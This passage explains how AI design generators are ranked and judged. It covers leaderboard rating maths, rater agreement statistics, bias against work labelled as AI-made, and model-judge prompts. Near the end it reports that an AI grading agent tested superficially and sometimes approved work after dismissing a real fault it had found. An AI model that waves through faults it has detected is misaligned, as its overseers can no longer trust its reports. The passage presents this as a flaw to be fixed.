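Extra terms in the ranking model can adjust for known biases in the votes. DSArena uses one for position preference. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Arena at the time, introduced "style control" to adjust text ratings for answer length and formatting. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. Style control would be much harder to apply to designs, since a poster's style is a large part of what people vote on.

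Contra instead starts every generator at 1500 and, after each comparison, changes its rating by 32 × (result − expected result), where a win is 1 and a loss is 0. Beating an equal opponent adds 16 points. The method is simple, but recent votes always count more than old ones, so the rating never settles. If a generator kept meeting equal opponents with fixed ratings, its own rating would still fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 53 points, however many votes it collected. Refitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes would avoid this.

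### What a gap in ratings means

The marketing *Creativity Benchmark* found a strength gap of 0.45 between the best and worst of 16 language models. With that gap, the best model should beat the worst with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.45)), or 61%. The gap is equivalent to 78 Elo points.

Companies advertise gaps of this size. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced a gain of 79 Elo points over the previous version, which also corresponds to an expected win rate of 61%. That is a real improvement, but a customer comparing single images from the two versions would still prefer the old one fairly often.

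Detecting smaller rating gaps takes many votes. For example, two entries in the Frontier Design Benchmark are rated 1739 and 1713. With a 26-point difference, the higher-rated entry should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−26/400)), or 53.7%, of the time, which is 3.7 percentage points above an even split.

With *n* independent votes on an evenly matched pair, the 95% interval for a win rate extends about 0.98/√*n* on either side, which comes to 0.037 at about 700 votes. If the true win rate is 53.7%, an interval from 700 votes would exclude 50% only about half the time, because the observed rate is about as likely to fall below 53.7% as above it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the evaluator needs about 1,400 votes.

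Arena's top two image generators are four points apart. By the same calculation, the leader would win 50.6% of direct votes, and confirming that lead would take about 29,000 of them. A leaderboard may need fewer because it also uses votes against shared opponents, but a lead that small shouldn't matter to anyone choosing an image generator.

### Where the intervals come from

For two evenly matched generators, the calculation above gives an Elo interval of roughly ±680/√*n*. That is ±48 points at 200 votes, where Design Arena typically stops calling results preliminary, and ±22 at Arena's minimum of 1,000. The rule fits small vote counts well. On LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025), a model with 1,647 votes had an interval of ±17, which matches the rule. For large vote counts, the rule's intervals are too narrow. LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) gave ±3 for a model with 649,795 votes,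 where the rule would give less than ±1. This may be partly because the rule ignores uncertainty in the opponents' ratings.

The bootstrap is a common way to get intervals for a whole ranking. Software draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and fits the model again. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of each generator's ratings forms its interval. Arena used to do this but switched to a direct formula because it is faster, according to LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which describes the site's published ranking code.

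Both methods can give intervals that are too narrow if they treat every vote as independent. In *FLOORA* (2026), ten people judged the same set of floor plans for each brief. One weak plan may lose ten votes, but those votes all concern one plan, and the generator might do better on the next brief. A standard correction divides the number of votes by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of votes per brief and *ρ* is the correlation between votes on the same brief. If *ρ* is 0.2, 700 votes are equivalent to about 250 independent votes when spread over 70 briefs, but only about 34 when spread over seven.

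The better bootstrap therefore resamples whole briefs and whole voters. *AutoDesign* (2026) did this with 11 reviewers and posters made from 100 papers. Its own system had a 64.0% chance of beating a randomly chosen rival, with an interval from 55.2% to 77.8%. The width of the interval reflects how few people voted.

Arena uses its intervals to give each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. On the web leaderboard of 29 December 2025, the second-placed model had a rating of 1480 ±17 and possible ranks from second to fifth.

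### Uneven matchups and circular preferences

Bradley-Terry gives each generator a single rating, so it can't represent preferences that run in a circle. Suppose voters prefer page A to page B for its idea, page B to page C for its tidiness, and page C to page A for its photographs, each time by 70 to 30. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, all three get the same rating, and the model wrongly predicts an even split in every matchup.

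Uneven matchups then produce a ranking that isn't in the raters' preferences. If the A–B pair gets 400 votes and the other two pairs get 100 each, the fit puts A first, C second and B last. It predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, although C actually beats A 70% of the time. If a different pair got the extra votes, a different page would come first.

None of the design leaderboards reports how common such circles are, and some voting procedures can't reveal them within a session. Huang and colleagues sort designs by asking only for comparisons that earlier answers haven't settled, so a reviewer who prefers A to B and B to C never compares A and C. They keep the inferred results separate from real votes. Design Arena's five comparisons can't reveal a circle either if the tie-breaker is between the two designs with one win each, as seems intended. Across many sessions, an evaluator can still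 check for circles by comparing each pair's actual win rate with the rate the fitted model predicts.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found very uneven sampling on Arena in early 2025. Some Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for the smaller company Reka was 3.3%. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. Arena's current policy is typically to sample public models at equal rates, with adjustments, and to reweight the votes so that sampling doesn't bias the scores. 3D GameDev Arena uses similar weights. In the example above, reweighting would make the three pages' scores equal again, but a single score per page still couldn't represent the circular preferences among them.

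It also can't replace missing votes. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, with the mix shifting from one kind to the other. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. When they retired the weaker one halfway through, the final order of all four changed, because its old results no longer described the current tasks. The same could happen if a design generator left a leaderboard just as users moved from landing pages to dashboards. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of Arena's 243 public models as silently retired, compared with 47 on the official list. Arena now keeps a public record of retirements. When it rebuilt its web leaderboard, it started without the old votes because people had cast them under different conditions.

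### Voters who recognise a generator

Hiding a generator's name doesn't help much if the image reveals which generator made it. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) shows that software can often identify the generator from the image. The method turns images into lists of numbers, averages those lists for each generator and assigns a new image to the generator with the closest average. It was highly accurate even when the researchers couldn't choose the prompts.

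The study tested software rather than ordinary voters, and doesn't show that anyone has rigged a leaderboard this way. But a company could use such a tool to vote for its own images, and regular voters may learn to recognise a generator's style because Arena tells them which generator made each image after every vote. For a generator that has won half of its 1,647 votes, 100 more votes in its favour against equal opponents would raise its rating by about 20 points, more than the ±17 interval on Arena's web leaderboard at that vote count.

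Design Arena uses automated tests to keep out bots, according to grace77, but its methodology page says every vote counts equally and none are filtered out. The tests wouldn't stop a person who votes for a favourite. Private panels are safer because the evaluator knows who the voters are and can limit how often each one votes.

### Many private entries, one published score

Suppose a company secretly enters 27 identical copies of a generator, and each copy gets a rating with an interval of ±20. The highest-rated copy will, on average, score about 20 points above the generator's true rating by luck alone. If the company publishes only that score, its generator will appear better than an equally good rival that was entered once.

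Singh and colleagues found that Meta had 27 private language models on Arena between January and March 2025, before the release of Llama 4, while Google had ten and academic laboratories had none. To test the effect of entering several models, they entered two identical copies of the image-reading model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

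LMArena replied that the identical copies had overlapping intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can discard the lower score still benefits from the noise. LMArena estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. This is close to what chance alone would produce. The much larger gain in Singh and colleagues' simulation deserves less weight because, as LMArena pointed out, its size depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. The paper also gives about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

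When variants really differ, testing them on Arena can help a company find its best model, in the sense of the one Arena's voters like most on Arena's requests. LMArena argues that this is good, and a buyer might agree. When Singh and colleagues trained a small language model partly on Arena data, its win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test of Arena-style questions, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. LMArena objected that a model, not people, had judged the answers to the Arena-style questions. The experiment also used text, so it is only weak evidence of what might happen with designs.

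LMArena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to every provider. Both sides have interests at stake, since several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies.

Arena still lets companies test as many private variants as its system can handle. It shares the results with the company and marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This removes most of the luck from the score, but outsiders can't see how many attempts a company made. The problem is easy to avoid in a private evaluation. Jung and colleagues allowed each tool up to two attempts at a brief and kept the first usable page, even if the second might have looked better.

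### Prompts unlike real work

A generator with one attractive template could do very well on "Create a sleek, modern landing page", a ready-made request on Arena's home page, but poorly on the pottery studio's brief, which specifies term dates, prices, a booking system and glaze colours. Public requests also repeat. Singh and colleagues found that about 20% of a sample of text prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025 were duplicates or near-duplicates.

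UI-Bench's briefs are more detailed, at 150 to 180 words, but they describe fictional clients generated by GPT-5. Creative Arena's main strength is that it starts from work that real clients paid for. However, Contra removes trademarks and client-specific terms and keeps the prompts generic, which may remove much of what made the original job difficult.

Voters may not judge a design by how well it follows its brief. One commenter in the *Launch HN* thread criticized the result of a Design Arena request for a website in the "brutalist" style, which is deliberately raw and plain. The commenter said the winner was the most attractive entry, but it used bright magenta and yellow and had almost nothing brutalist about it. Another commenter believed that people comparing images nearly always pick the one that follows the prompt better. These are anecdotes, and both commenters could be right for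 different kinds of design.

An agency can settle this question for its own work by showing raters 70 briefs from finished jobs, with the awkward client details left in, each beside the two designs being compared. After each overall vote, it should ask the rater whether each page did what the client had asked.

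## How far human raters agree, and what sways them

A split vote can mean that raters have different tastes, or that they share a weak preference and their votes are noisy. Suppose ten web designers vote on the pottery studio's two pages, and page A wins by six votes to four. Six of them may firmly prefer page A and four may firmly prefer page B, in which case they would all vote the same way next week. Or all ten may find the choice so close that each would pick page A about six times in ten, and next week's result could easily be five to five. The vote count is the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

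### Statistics for agreement

The agreement rate is the share of designs or pairs on which two people give the same answer. It's easy to understand, but people sometimes agree by luck, and they do so more often when one answer is very common. Suppose two reviewers check 100 pages for overlapping text:

| | Second reviewer: overlap | Second reviewer: no overlap | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reviewer: overlap | 5 | 5 | 10 |
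| First reviewer: no overlap | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 pages. But each of them reports overlap on 10% of pages, and two people who marked pages at random at that rate would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate between two people for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

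Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The low value makes sense, because the reviewers agreed on only five of the 15 pages that at least one had flagged.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters, even when some raters skip some designs. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For ratings, researchers usually measure disagreement as the squared difference between two scores, so a 1 and a 5 count as sixteen times the disagreement of a 4 and a 5.

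Kendall's W is for rankings. If *m* people each rank *k* designs, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each design's rank total and the average total, then:

W = 12*S* / [*m*²(*k*³ − *k*)]

If five designers rank four pages and the rank totals are 8, 11, 14 and 17, *S* is 45 and W is 0.36. This W suggests more agreement than there is, because W can't be negative and random rankings by *m* people give an average W of 1/*m*, which is 0.20 for five people. The average rank correlation between pairs of designers, (*m*W − 1) / (*m* − 1), is easier to interpret because random rankings give zero on average. In this example, the correlation is 0.20.

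The intraclass correlation measures the share of variance in numerical ratings that comes from differences between the designs. Suppose those differences contribute a variance of 0.25, differences in rater strictness contribute another 0.25, and everything else contributes 0.50. The coefficient is 0.25 if strictness counts as disagreement and 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33 if it doesn't. An evaluator who plans to reject every design rated below 3 needs the first version, since a strict rater would reject more designs. The second is enough for a ranking in which every rater scores every design.

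### What averaging does

Researchers report some of these coefficients for one rater and others for the average of a whole panel. The formula that Amabile used for her panels, usually called the Spearman-Brown formula, converts one into the other. Take ratings with a variance of 1, of which a part *r* comes from a judgement that all the raters share. The other 1 − *r* is particular to each rater. Averaging *n* raters leaves the shared part alone and divides the individual part by *n*, so the reliability of the average is:

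*r* / [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*] = *nr* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.25, averaging the scores of three raters raises it to 0.50, and averaging twelve raises it to 0.80. Reaching 0.90 would take 27 raters, so the last few people on a large panel add little.

The formula counts all disagreement between raters as error, including differences in taste. Suppose six of twelve designers give page A a 5 and page B a 1, and the other six do the reverse. Both pages average 3, a score none of the designers gave them, and so tie with a dull third page that all twelve rate 3.

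Unrelated tastes are harder to spot than opposite tastes because they lower the reliability coefficient less. Suppose six designers reward boldness and six reward tidiness, and the bold designs are no more or less tidy than the rest. Ratings from two designers in the same camp correlate at 0.5, and ratings from two in different camps correlate at 0. The average correlation over all 66 pairs is 0.23, which gives the panel a respectable reliability of 0.78. Yet the panel's average score would correlate at only about 0.65 with what either camp likes, compared with 0.93 for the average of that camp's own six members. The evaluator would have to look at the individual ratings to notice the split.

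### The Human Creativity Benchmark

Hopkins and colleagues published their benchmark in June 2026 to show that professional disagreement about design contains useful information. They recruited 28 professionals from 13 countries to judge landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. The work had three phases. In ideation the professionals looked for a promising direction, in mockup they judged how well the generators developed it, and in refinement they judged specific edits to nearly finished work. For each prompt, a professional compared the four generators' outputs in all six pairs, then rated each output from 1 to 5 on prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal.

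The paper reports 93 prompts, 5,940 votes, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written comments, but its appendix describes released files with 95 prompts, 3,174 votes, 2,116 sets of ratings and 2,247 comments. The smaller vote count fits the study design better. A professional casts six votes and rates four outputs each time they judge a prompt, so 3,174 votes and 2,116 sets of ratings both imply 529 such sessions. The plan of five professionals per kind of work and six prompts per phase implies 450 sessions.

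Hopkins and colleagues give Kendall's W by phase for two kinds of work. The table adds the average correlation between two designers and the range of Krippendorff's alpha across the four generators. The correlation is based on the assumption that five people ranked the four outputs.

| Work and phase | Kendall's W | Average correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising images, ideation | 0.345 | 0.18 | −0.05 to 0.48 |
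| Advertising images, mockup | 0.436 | 0.30 | −0.13 to 0.18 |
| Advertising images, refinement | 0.549 | 0.44 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Landing pages, ideation | 0.484 | 0.36 | −0.06 to 0.08 |
| Landing pages, mockup | 0.293 | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.17 |
| Landing pages, refinement | 0.333 | 0.17 | −0.08 to 0.21 |

On advertising images, the professionals agreed more as the work neared completion. The share of their comments that mentioned typography rose from 3% in ideation to about 34% in refinement. This may explain the higher agreement, since people can more easily agree on whether type is readable than on a campaign's direction.

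Agreement on landing pages fell instead. In ideation, Claude Opus 4.6 won 80% of its comparisons and GPT-5.3 Codex won 25%. By refinement, all four generators were making acceptable pages, and their win rates ranged only from 40% to 60%. A Friedman test, which checks whether the generators' ratings differ by more than chance, showed a clear difference in ideation but not in mockup (*p* = 0.37) or refinement (*p* = 0.47). Hopkins and colleagues conclude that personal taste decided the later votes, and some written comments support this. But random variation in the votes would produce the same fall in agreement once the pages were about equally good.

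The alphas for landing pages in ideation are close to zero, even though W was highest there, probably because Hopkins and colleagues calculated alpha separately for each generator. Designers can agree that Claude's pages beat GPT's without agreeing on which of Claude's pages is best, especially if Claude's pages are all of similar quality. Only one of the paper's 60 alphas exceeds 0.67, a common minimum for even tentative conclusions. A ranking of generators can therefore be fairly sound even when the scores of individual designs are unreliable.

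For brand images in ideation, Gemini 3 Image took first place more often than GPT Image 1.5 (38% to 33%) but won a smaller share of its head-to-head comparisons (49% to 63%). It seems more likely that Gemini did very well on some prompts and badly on others than that half the panel loved its images and half disliked them. The alpha for Gemini's images was 0.59, one of the highest in the study, so the professionals mostly agreed about which of them were good.

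Hopkins and colleagues' main claim is that agreement depends on the criterion. They report that raters consistently agreed more on whether a design followed the prompt than on its visual appeal, and that agreement was high where text was illegible or the visual hierarchy was broken. This is plausible, but they describe it in words and don't tabulate a coefficient for each criterion, so a reader can't tell how large the difference is.

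The authors work at Contra, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its Contra Labs division, which it describes as a "data and evaluation lab for creative AI", advertises access to creative experts who can help "fine-tune AI for style, tone, and taste". Contra sells professionals' judgements, so it benefits if AI developers believe that a single average score discards valuable judgements. Other researchers can check the argument using the released data, though.

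### Twenty designers and the same 600 pairs

The benchmark had only about five people judging each kind of work. *DesignPref* (2025) gives a better estimate of how much individual designers agree, because 20 designers, all with at least a year of professional experience, judged the same 600 pairs of mobile screens. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the screens from 100 descriptions. Each designer chose the better screen in each pair and said whether it was "much better".

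The designers' agreement rate of 62.4% gives a kappa of (0.624 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.248, and alpha was the same. Alpha fell to 0.104 when the researchers also counted the strength of each preference, partly because the designers used "much better" so differently. One used it for a single pair out of 600, and another for 94% of the pairs.

Agreement also depended on the kind of screen. Designers agreed 72% of the time on forms but only 54% to 57% on login screens, camera interfaces, media players and pages of terms. Across the 20 kinds of screen, designers agreed more where they more often called one screen "much better" (*r* = 0.77), as one would expect if they agree mainly when one screen is clearly superior.

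The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.87 for the average of all 20 designers' votes. A second panel of 20 similar designers would therefore produce much the same vote shares, even though any two of its members would often disagree.

The researchers then tested whether a model could predict a designer's choices better from that designer's own past choices than from everyone's. They started with UIClip, a model that scores how well a screenshot matches a description of a good screen. They trained a separate copy for each designer on that designer's judgements of 360 pairs, and one more copy on the judgements of all 20 designers, twenty times as much data. On new pairs, the personal models predicted the designer's choice 60.2% of the time and the pooled model 57.5%. GPT-5 gained less from the designer's own judgements. It was right 58.9% of the time after seeing eight of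 them, 57.6% after seeing the panel's averaged judgements, and 57.7% with no examples.

These gains are small, and the pooled UIClip was better at predicting the exact answer, including its strength, by 41.2% to 34.4%. Another designer picked at random would match a given designer's choice about 62% of the time, slightly more often than the best personal model. The majority vote of the other 19 designers would do better, perhaps up to 75%. Personal data helped some weak predictors a little, but nobody compared the personal models with the majority vote, so the experiment doesn't show that a personal model beats a good estimate of what most designers prefer.

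### Is disagreement error or taste?

An evaluator should average scores from more raters if their disagreement is error, but if their tastes differ, the average hides something a developer would want to know, such as that half of the clients would love the hand-drawn pot.

Much of the disagreement between raters is probably error. The designers in *DesignPref* had about 90 minutes to judge 600 pairs, or about nine seconds per pair, and the researchers noticed some of them changing their answers before settling on one. Even people with identical tastes would often disagree if they judged close pairs at that speed. Raters also agree more when one design is clearly better, which fits this explanation but would happen if their tastes differed too.

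Designers' own explanations are part of the evidence that their disagreements reflect taste rather than random error. Thirteen of the 20 designers returned to explain their choices on 106 pairs that had split the panel almost evenly. Some wanted calm screens with few options, while others wanted to see everything at once. They also disagreed about light and dark colour themes, decorative pictures, and whether a screen should emphasise one main button or offer more features. These are recognisable differences between designers, with coherent reasons that random slips wouldn't have.

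But the designers could see their earlier choice as they wrote, and people are good at finding reasons for a choice they have already made, even an arbitrary one. The researchers could have measured how many choices were stable by hiding the earlier ones and asking the designers to choose again before explaining. The personal models are somewhat better evidence of stable taste, because nobody can predict random slips from a person's past choices. If the gain of almost three points is real, at least some of the disagreement comes from stable taste.

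Having the same person judge the same pair twice would settle much of this. Let *b* be the agreement rate between two designers and *s* the rate at which a designer repeats their own earlier choice. Assume that every designer has a settled preference on each pair and accidentally picks the wrong screen at some fixed rate. The share of pairs on which two designers really prefer different screens is then:

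*t* = ½ × [1 − (2*b* − 1) / (2*s* − 1)]

With *b* at 0.624, if designers matched their own earlier choices 62.4% of the time, all the disagreement between them would be error, not differences in taste. If they matched themselves 80% of the time, they would really differ on 29% of pairs, and at 95% they would differ on 36%. Each designer in the study judged a pair only once, so any of these could be true. The formula is also a simplification, because people make more mistakes on close pairs. An evaluator who shows raters the same pairs twice to measure their consistency should wait a few days, swap the left and right designs, and mix the repeats with new pairs so that raters don't just remember their first answer.

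An easier test needs no repeat votes, provided that the evaluator stores an anonymous identifier with every vote. People with stable tastes should take the same side consistently, so the designers who prefer the dark login screen should tend to prefer dark screens elsewhere. If the split falls between different people each time, error is the better explanation. A detailed rubric may also raise agreement, but that wouldn't show which explanation was right, since raters may be making fewer mistakes or adopting the taste the rubric prescribes.

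The evidence doesn't support putting a percentage on either share, because neither study measured how consistent its raters were. The decision at hand matters more than those percentages. The pottery studio can publish only one page, so it reasonably wants to know which page most prospective students prefer. A company whose generator serves thousands of clients should also want to know whether its designs divide people, because it could offer a choice of styles.

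### When raters think AI made the design

The label "made by AI" can shift every rater's scores without reducing agreement, as the labels on children's and adults' collages did.

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combined experiments in which people viewed art they believed AI had made. The AI label had a small negative effect on emotional responses and liking, based on 94 measurements from 27 studies. It had a moderate negative effect on how people understood the work, including how much skill and creativity they saw in it, based on 49 measurements from 26 studies. It also had a small effect on how people perceived basic features such as colour, but only six studies measured this. By convention, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation and a moderate one about half. The label therefore probably biases ratings of creativity more than ratings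 of looks.

The effects varied a lot between studies. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, reports that they were stronger among older people and in online experiments. This is a problem for evaluators because most large votes take place online. The experiments dated from January 2017 to September 2024, and many described the AI as an independent artist. A client who knows that an agency used AI as a tool might react less strongly.

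More recent work suggests that the bias persists with current generators. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, made paintings with Gemini 3 Pro Image and kept 94 that people couldn't reliably tell from human work. They told participants that some were by people and others by AI, and swapped the labels for other participants. People liked the same paintings less with the AI label. The bias was much smaller when participants had to remember a four-digit number while looking, which left them less attention for thinking about the picture. It also shrank when each painting came with a short text about its meaning. If this carries over to design, the label should affect quick votes less than slow ratings with written reasons, which evaluators often regard as more careful.

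The clearest figure for how an AI label affects ratings comes from creative writing. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people, according to the abstract that Lewis (2026) reprints in *Selling Advice*. People rated writing 6.2% lower on average when they learned that AI had produced it, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. That would lower a rating of 4.00 to 3.75. In the refinement phase of the Human Creativity Benchmark, only 0.30 points separated the best and worst generators' landing pages on visual appeal, so putting an AI label on one of the four could nearly have reversed their order. Labelling all four would distort the ranking much less, since the penalty would apply to every page. The label matters most when an evaluator compares AI designs with human ones. Model judges may also react to the label, but that is a separate question from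 how people react.

People still guess who made a picture when the label is hidden. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed a public test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a person or AI, and then named a favourite. Half of the participants got no more than 60% right. After adjustment for the person and the picture, people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if they named it as a favourite. This held for all 50 pictures, and about as strongly for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones.

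There are two obvious explanations. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did. Both are possible in the test, where people named their favourite after judging all the pictures. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. With each extra point on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to answer "human". The second explanation fits this result better because the ratings came first, but people may already have formed a suspicion while reading.

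Evaluators shouldn't ask raters to guess who made each design and then adjust the scores for the answer. If raters base that guess on how much they like a page, the adjustment would remove part of the quality that the evaluator wants to measure. It is better to tell a random half of the panel, truthfully, that AI made every design. If both halves rank the designs in the same order, suspicion of AI isn't affecting the ranking much. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* reports that people tend to associate AI images with simple, regular compositions and artificial colours, so some styles may attract more suspicion than others.

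### Order and fatigue

There is less evidence about order and fatigue in design evaluations, but a simple example shows why they matter. Suppose twelve people rate 60 pages in the same order and gradually become more generous, until they are giving a full point more than at the start. They share no taste, and apart from the drift their ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.8. Any two people's ratings would still correlate at about 0.12, which gives the panel a reliability of 0.61. The late pages would also score higher than they deserve. Amabile's rule that each judge should rate in a different random order prevents both problems.

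The order of the questions may matter less. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues in which 65 people rated how attractive 60 images were and judged whether a computer had made them. Some did the rating first and others the judging. People gave lower ratings to the images they took for computer-generated, whichever task came first, but the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest effect of order.

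Random order spreads the effects of rater fatigue evenly across the designs, so tired raters make the scores noisier without favouring any design. The evaluator can measure how much consistency is lost by showing some of the first pairs again near the end, and comparing how often people repeat their choice with how often they do so after a break. If consistency drops after 40 minutes, say, two short sessions will give better data than one long one. The repeated pairs would also provide the self-agreement rate needed for the argument about taste.

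### When one quality affects the rating of another

Raters may give a polished page higher marks for qualities that have little to do with polish. In the refinement phase of the Human Creativity Benchmark, ratings of usability and visual appeal correlated at 0.82, so either rating predicts two-thirds of the variation in the other. Hopkins and colleagues nevertheless treat their three criteria as different kinds of judgement.

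Part of the overlap is probably real, because illegible type makes an advertisement both ugly and hard to use. The procedure may have added to it. Each professional voted on all six pairs, saw the resulting ranking and explained it, then rated the same outputs on one criterion after another. Someone who has just seen a page come first may hesitate to give it a 2 for usability. An evaluator who needs separate scores could have different people rate each criterion, or at least have each person rate every design on one criterion before starting the next.

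Instructions can help too. Jeffries got more consistent creativity ratings from designers by telling them to ignore technical execution and looks. To check whether such an instruction works, the evaluator could show half of the raters page A with the overlapping headline and the other half a copy without the overlap. Both copies have the same idea, so if the tidy one scores higher for its idea, polish is affecting that score.

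### Experts and everyone else

Expertise affects both how consistent raters are and what they like. By the Spearman-Brown formula, about 43 students would match the reliability of the ten expert poets in the poetry study that Cseh and Jeffries cite. The 43 students may well cost less than the ten poets, but their ratings would reliably measure what students like, which could be quite different from what poets like.

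An evaluator can correlate two groups' average scores to find out whether they want different things, but noise in the scores lowers the correlation. Suppose the designers' average has a reliability of 0.80 and the prospective pottery students' average 0.70. Even if the two groups had exactly the same taste, their averages would correlate at only √(0.80 × 0.70), or about 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.60 would therefore correspond to an underlying one of about 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80, making the designers a decent but imperfect guide to the students' taste. With a correlation of 0.30, the designers would be a poor guide, and the studio should ask the students instead.

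## Building a model judge that writes critiques

### From brief to score

For the pottery studio, software would first settle the yes-or-no items in the rubric, such as contrast and overlap. It would then send the model judge a screenshot of one page, the brief, and an instruction like this:

> Review this landing page for a pottery studio that wants to sell evening classes and take bookings. The image shows the whole page at laptop width. Describe the headline, the pictures, the main button and the order of the sections. Then name the best design decision and the worst problem. Say where the problem is, what a good page would do there, and how to fix it. Finally, score mood, composition and idea as 0, 1 or 2, using the descriptions below. Ignore anything the image can't show, such as whether the button works.

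For page A, the model might return:

> A drawn pot fills the left half of the page, with the term dates along its curve and a pale booking button below. The pot is the best decision, because it shows what the classes are about and carries the dates. The worst problem is that the headline's last line runs over the pot's rim. A headline should sit on a plain background, so this one should move up one line. The scores are 2 for mood, 1 for composition and 2 for idea.

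Software reads the three scores, converts them into points and adds the points from the checks. If page B gets the same ratings as in the earlier example, the two pages tie at 70 points again. The evaluator can report the tie, or send both screenshots in another request and ask which page suits the brief better. It's safer to ask twice, swapping the order of the pages, and to accept a winner only if both answers agree.

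*DesignTaste* instructs its judge to treat the brief as context, not as a checklist of things the picture must contain. The prompt also says that a restrained design can earn high marks and that a lack of evidence for some ambition doesn't count as a failure. Without these instructions, a judge might mark down a quiet poster for leaving out a product that the brief mentions in passing.

### What the judge sees

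The brief belongs in the prompt because people, at least, judge creativity more consistently when they have it. In *Evaluating Text Creativity Across Diverse Domains* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three people rated 400 pairs of short texts without the request behind them, and their ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.59. With a shared request, it rose to 0.75. For example, "Your neighbour's alarm" is hard to rate on its own, but it is a decent joke as an answer to what wakes you up besides an alarm.

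A model that receives a page's code along with a screenshot may rely on the code. In *AUV-Bench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to repair web pages with planted visual flaws, with and without screenshots. Without them, Kimi K3's success rate fell only from 57.3% to 53.8%, while Qwen3.8-Max's fell from 54.7% to 25.3%. The models kept a diagnosis they had written earlier while viewing the screenshots, so the test probably understates how much they needed the images. An evaluator who wants to measure appearance can avoid the problem by sending only the screenshot.

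Neither a screenshot nor code reliably shows what happens when someone uses the page. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) warns that a judge can give an interface a high score even when its controls can't submit what the user entered. The researchers had a simulated user operate the interfaces and checked the result in a database, then used the mismatches to revise the scoring rules in two rounds.

Another solution is a judge that clicks through the page itself. In the two-agent system from Anthropic described earlier, the grading agent controls a browser, explores the live page and takes screenshots before it scores each criterion and writes a critique. Prithvi Rajasekaran, whom InfoQ (2026) identifies as an engineering lead at the company, ran 5 to 15 rounds of building and grading per page, which took up to four hours. When Rajasekaran used a similar agent to test whole applications, it tested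 superficially, and it sometimes found a real fault, then concluded it was minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote the prompt to correct them. This took several rounds, and the agent still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

An agent like this could find that the pottery studio's form loses the chosen class when a visitor goes back a step. Using one on a poster would waste time. For pages, a quick script can also run first and reject the obviously broken ones. *WebGen-R1* (2026) does this during training, running its visual judge only on pages that have passed structural checks.

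### Scoring one design or comparing two

A model judge may miss a flaw when it scores a page alone but notice it in a comparison. Deng and colleagues took 660 web pages and damaged a few elements on each, for example by upsetting the spacing or typography. They had two models score the pages on eight criteria from 1 to 5. The damage left the overall score unchanged for 83.5% of pages with Qwen3.7-Plus and 86.4% with Qwen3.8-Max. When the same models saw the clean and damaged versions together, they picked out the damaged one 60.8% and 79.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 did best on that task, at 91.1%.

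The two tests weren't equally hard. In the comparison, the models were told that one version was damaged and had to identify it. A five-point scale leaves little room to record a small flaw, and a designer might also give both versions a 4. But a developer who wants to know whether a change made a page slightly worse should show the judge both versions.

Like human votes, a model judge's comparisons don't show whether the winning design is good. In the same benchmark, a model judge picked Kimi K3's pages in 79.5% of comparisons with other models' pages, but those pages averaged only 3.18 out of 5 on a scale adjusted to match designers' ratings.

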